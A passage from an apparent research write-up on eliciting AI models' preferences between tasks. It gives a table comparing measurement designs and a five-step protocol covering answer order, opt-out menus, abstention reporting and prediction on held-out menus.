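| Separate scores for each option | Often lost when options are close | Coarse | Equal scores can hide a preference |
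| Parametric variation | Good if the choice switches once | In units of the changed property | Can separate indifference from an indeterminate preference if both options vary |
| Mixture of rankings | One for each ranking | One for each ranking | Estimates the share of random choices, given many pairs |

The two-stage design covers the most ground for its cost, and parametric variation adds most when the abstaining trials split about evenly.

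### A short protocol

1. Ask every question in both orders and average the results in log-odds. Experiments on models have tested this step thoroughly, and position effects are often large enough to change the result.
2. Use at least two menus, one forced and one with a neutral option or opt-out, in separate conversations. Experiments have shown that the menu can change the result, and studies of people have tested the two-stage design. Using fresh conversations to prevent one answer from influencing the next is sensible but only argued for.
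3. Report the abstention rate beside the preference among the remaining choices, with the bounds. In the example this would read "60% equal; metaphors 75% of the rest; 30% to 90% if forced". The bounds are arithmetic, given their assumption. That reporting them leads to better conclusions is only argued for.
4. Include a few pairs with a predictable answer, and improve one option in steps. Zhao and colleagues' results support the first part for judging answers, and Ajayi and colleagues tested the second on stated outcomes. Neither has been tried on choices between tasks with an opt-out.
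5. Predict the choices on a menu that played no part in the fitting, and record the prediction first. If the metaphors beat sorting 75% of the time and "do nothing" 60% of the time, Luce's rule predicts shares of 50%, 17% and 33% when all three are on offer. The closest test, in *Rigel-Ladon*, used questions with right answers and predicted accuracy better than probabilities. For preferences, this step is only argued for.
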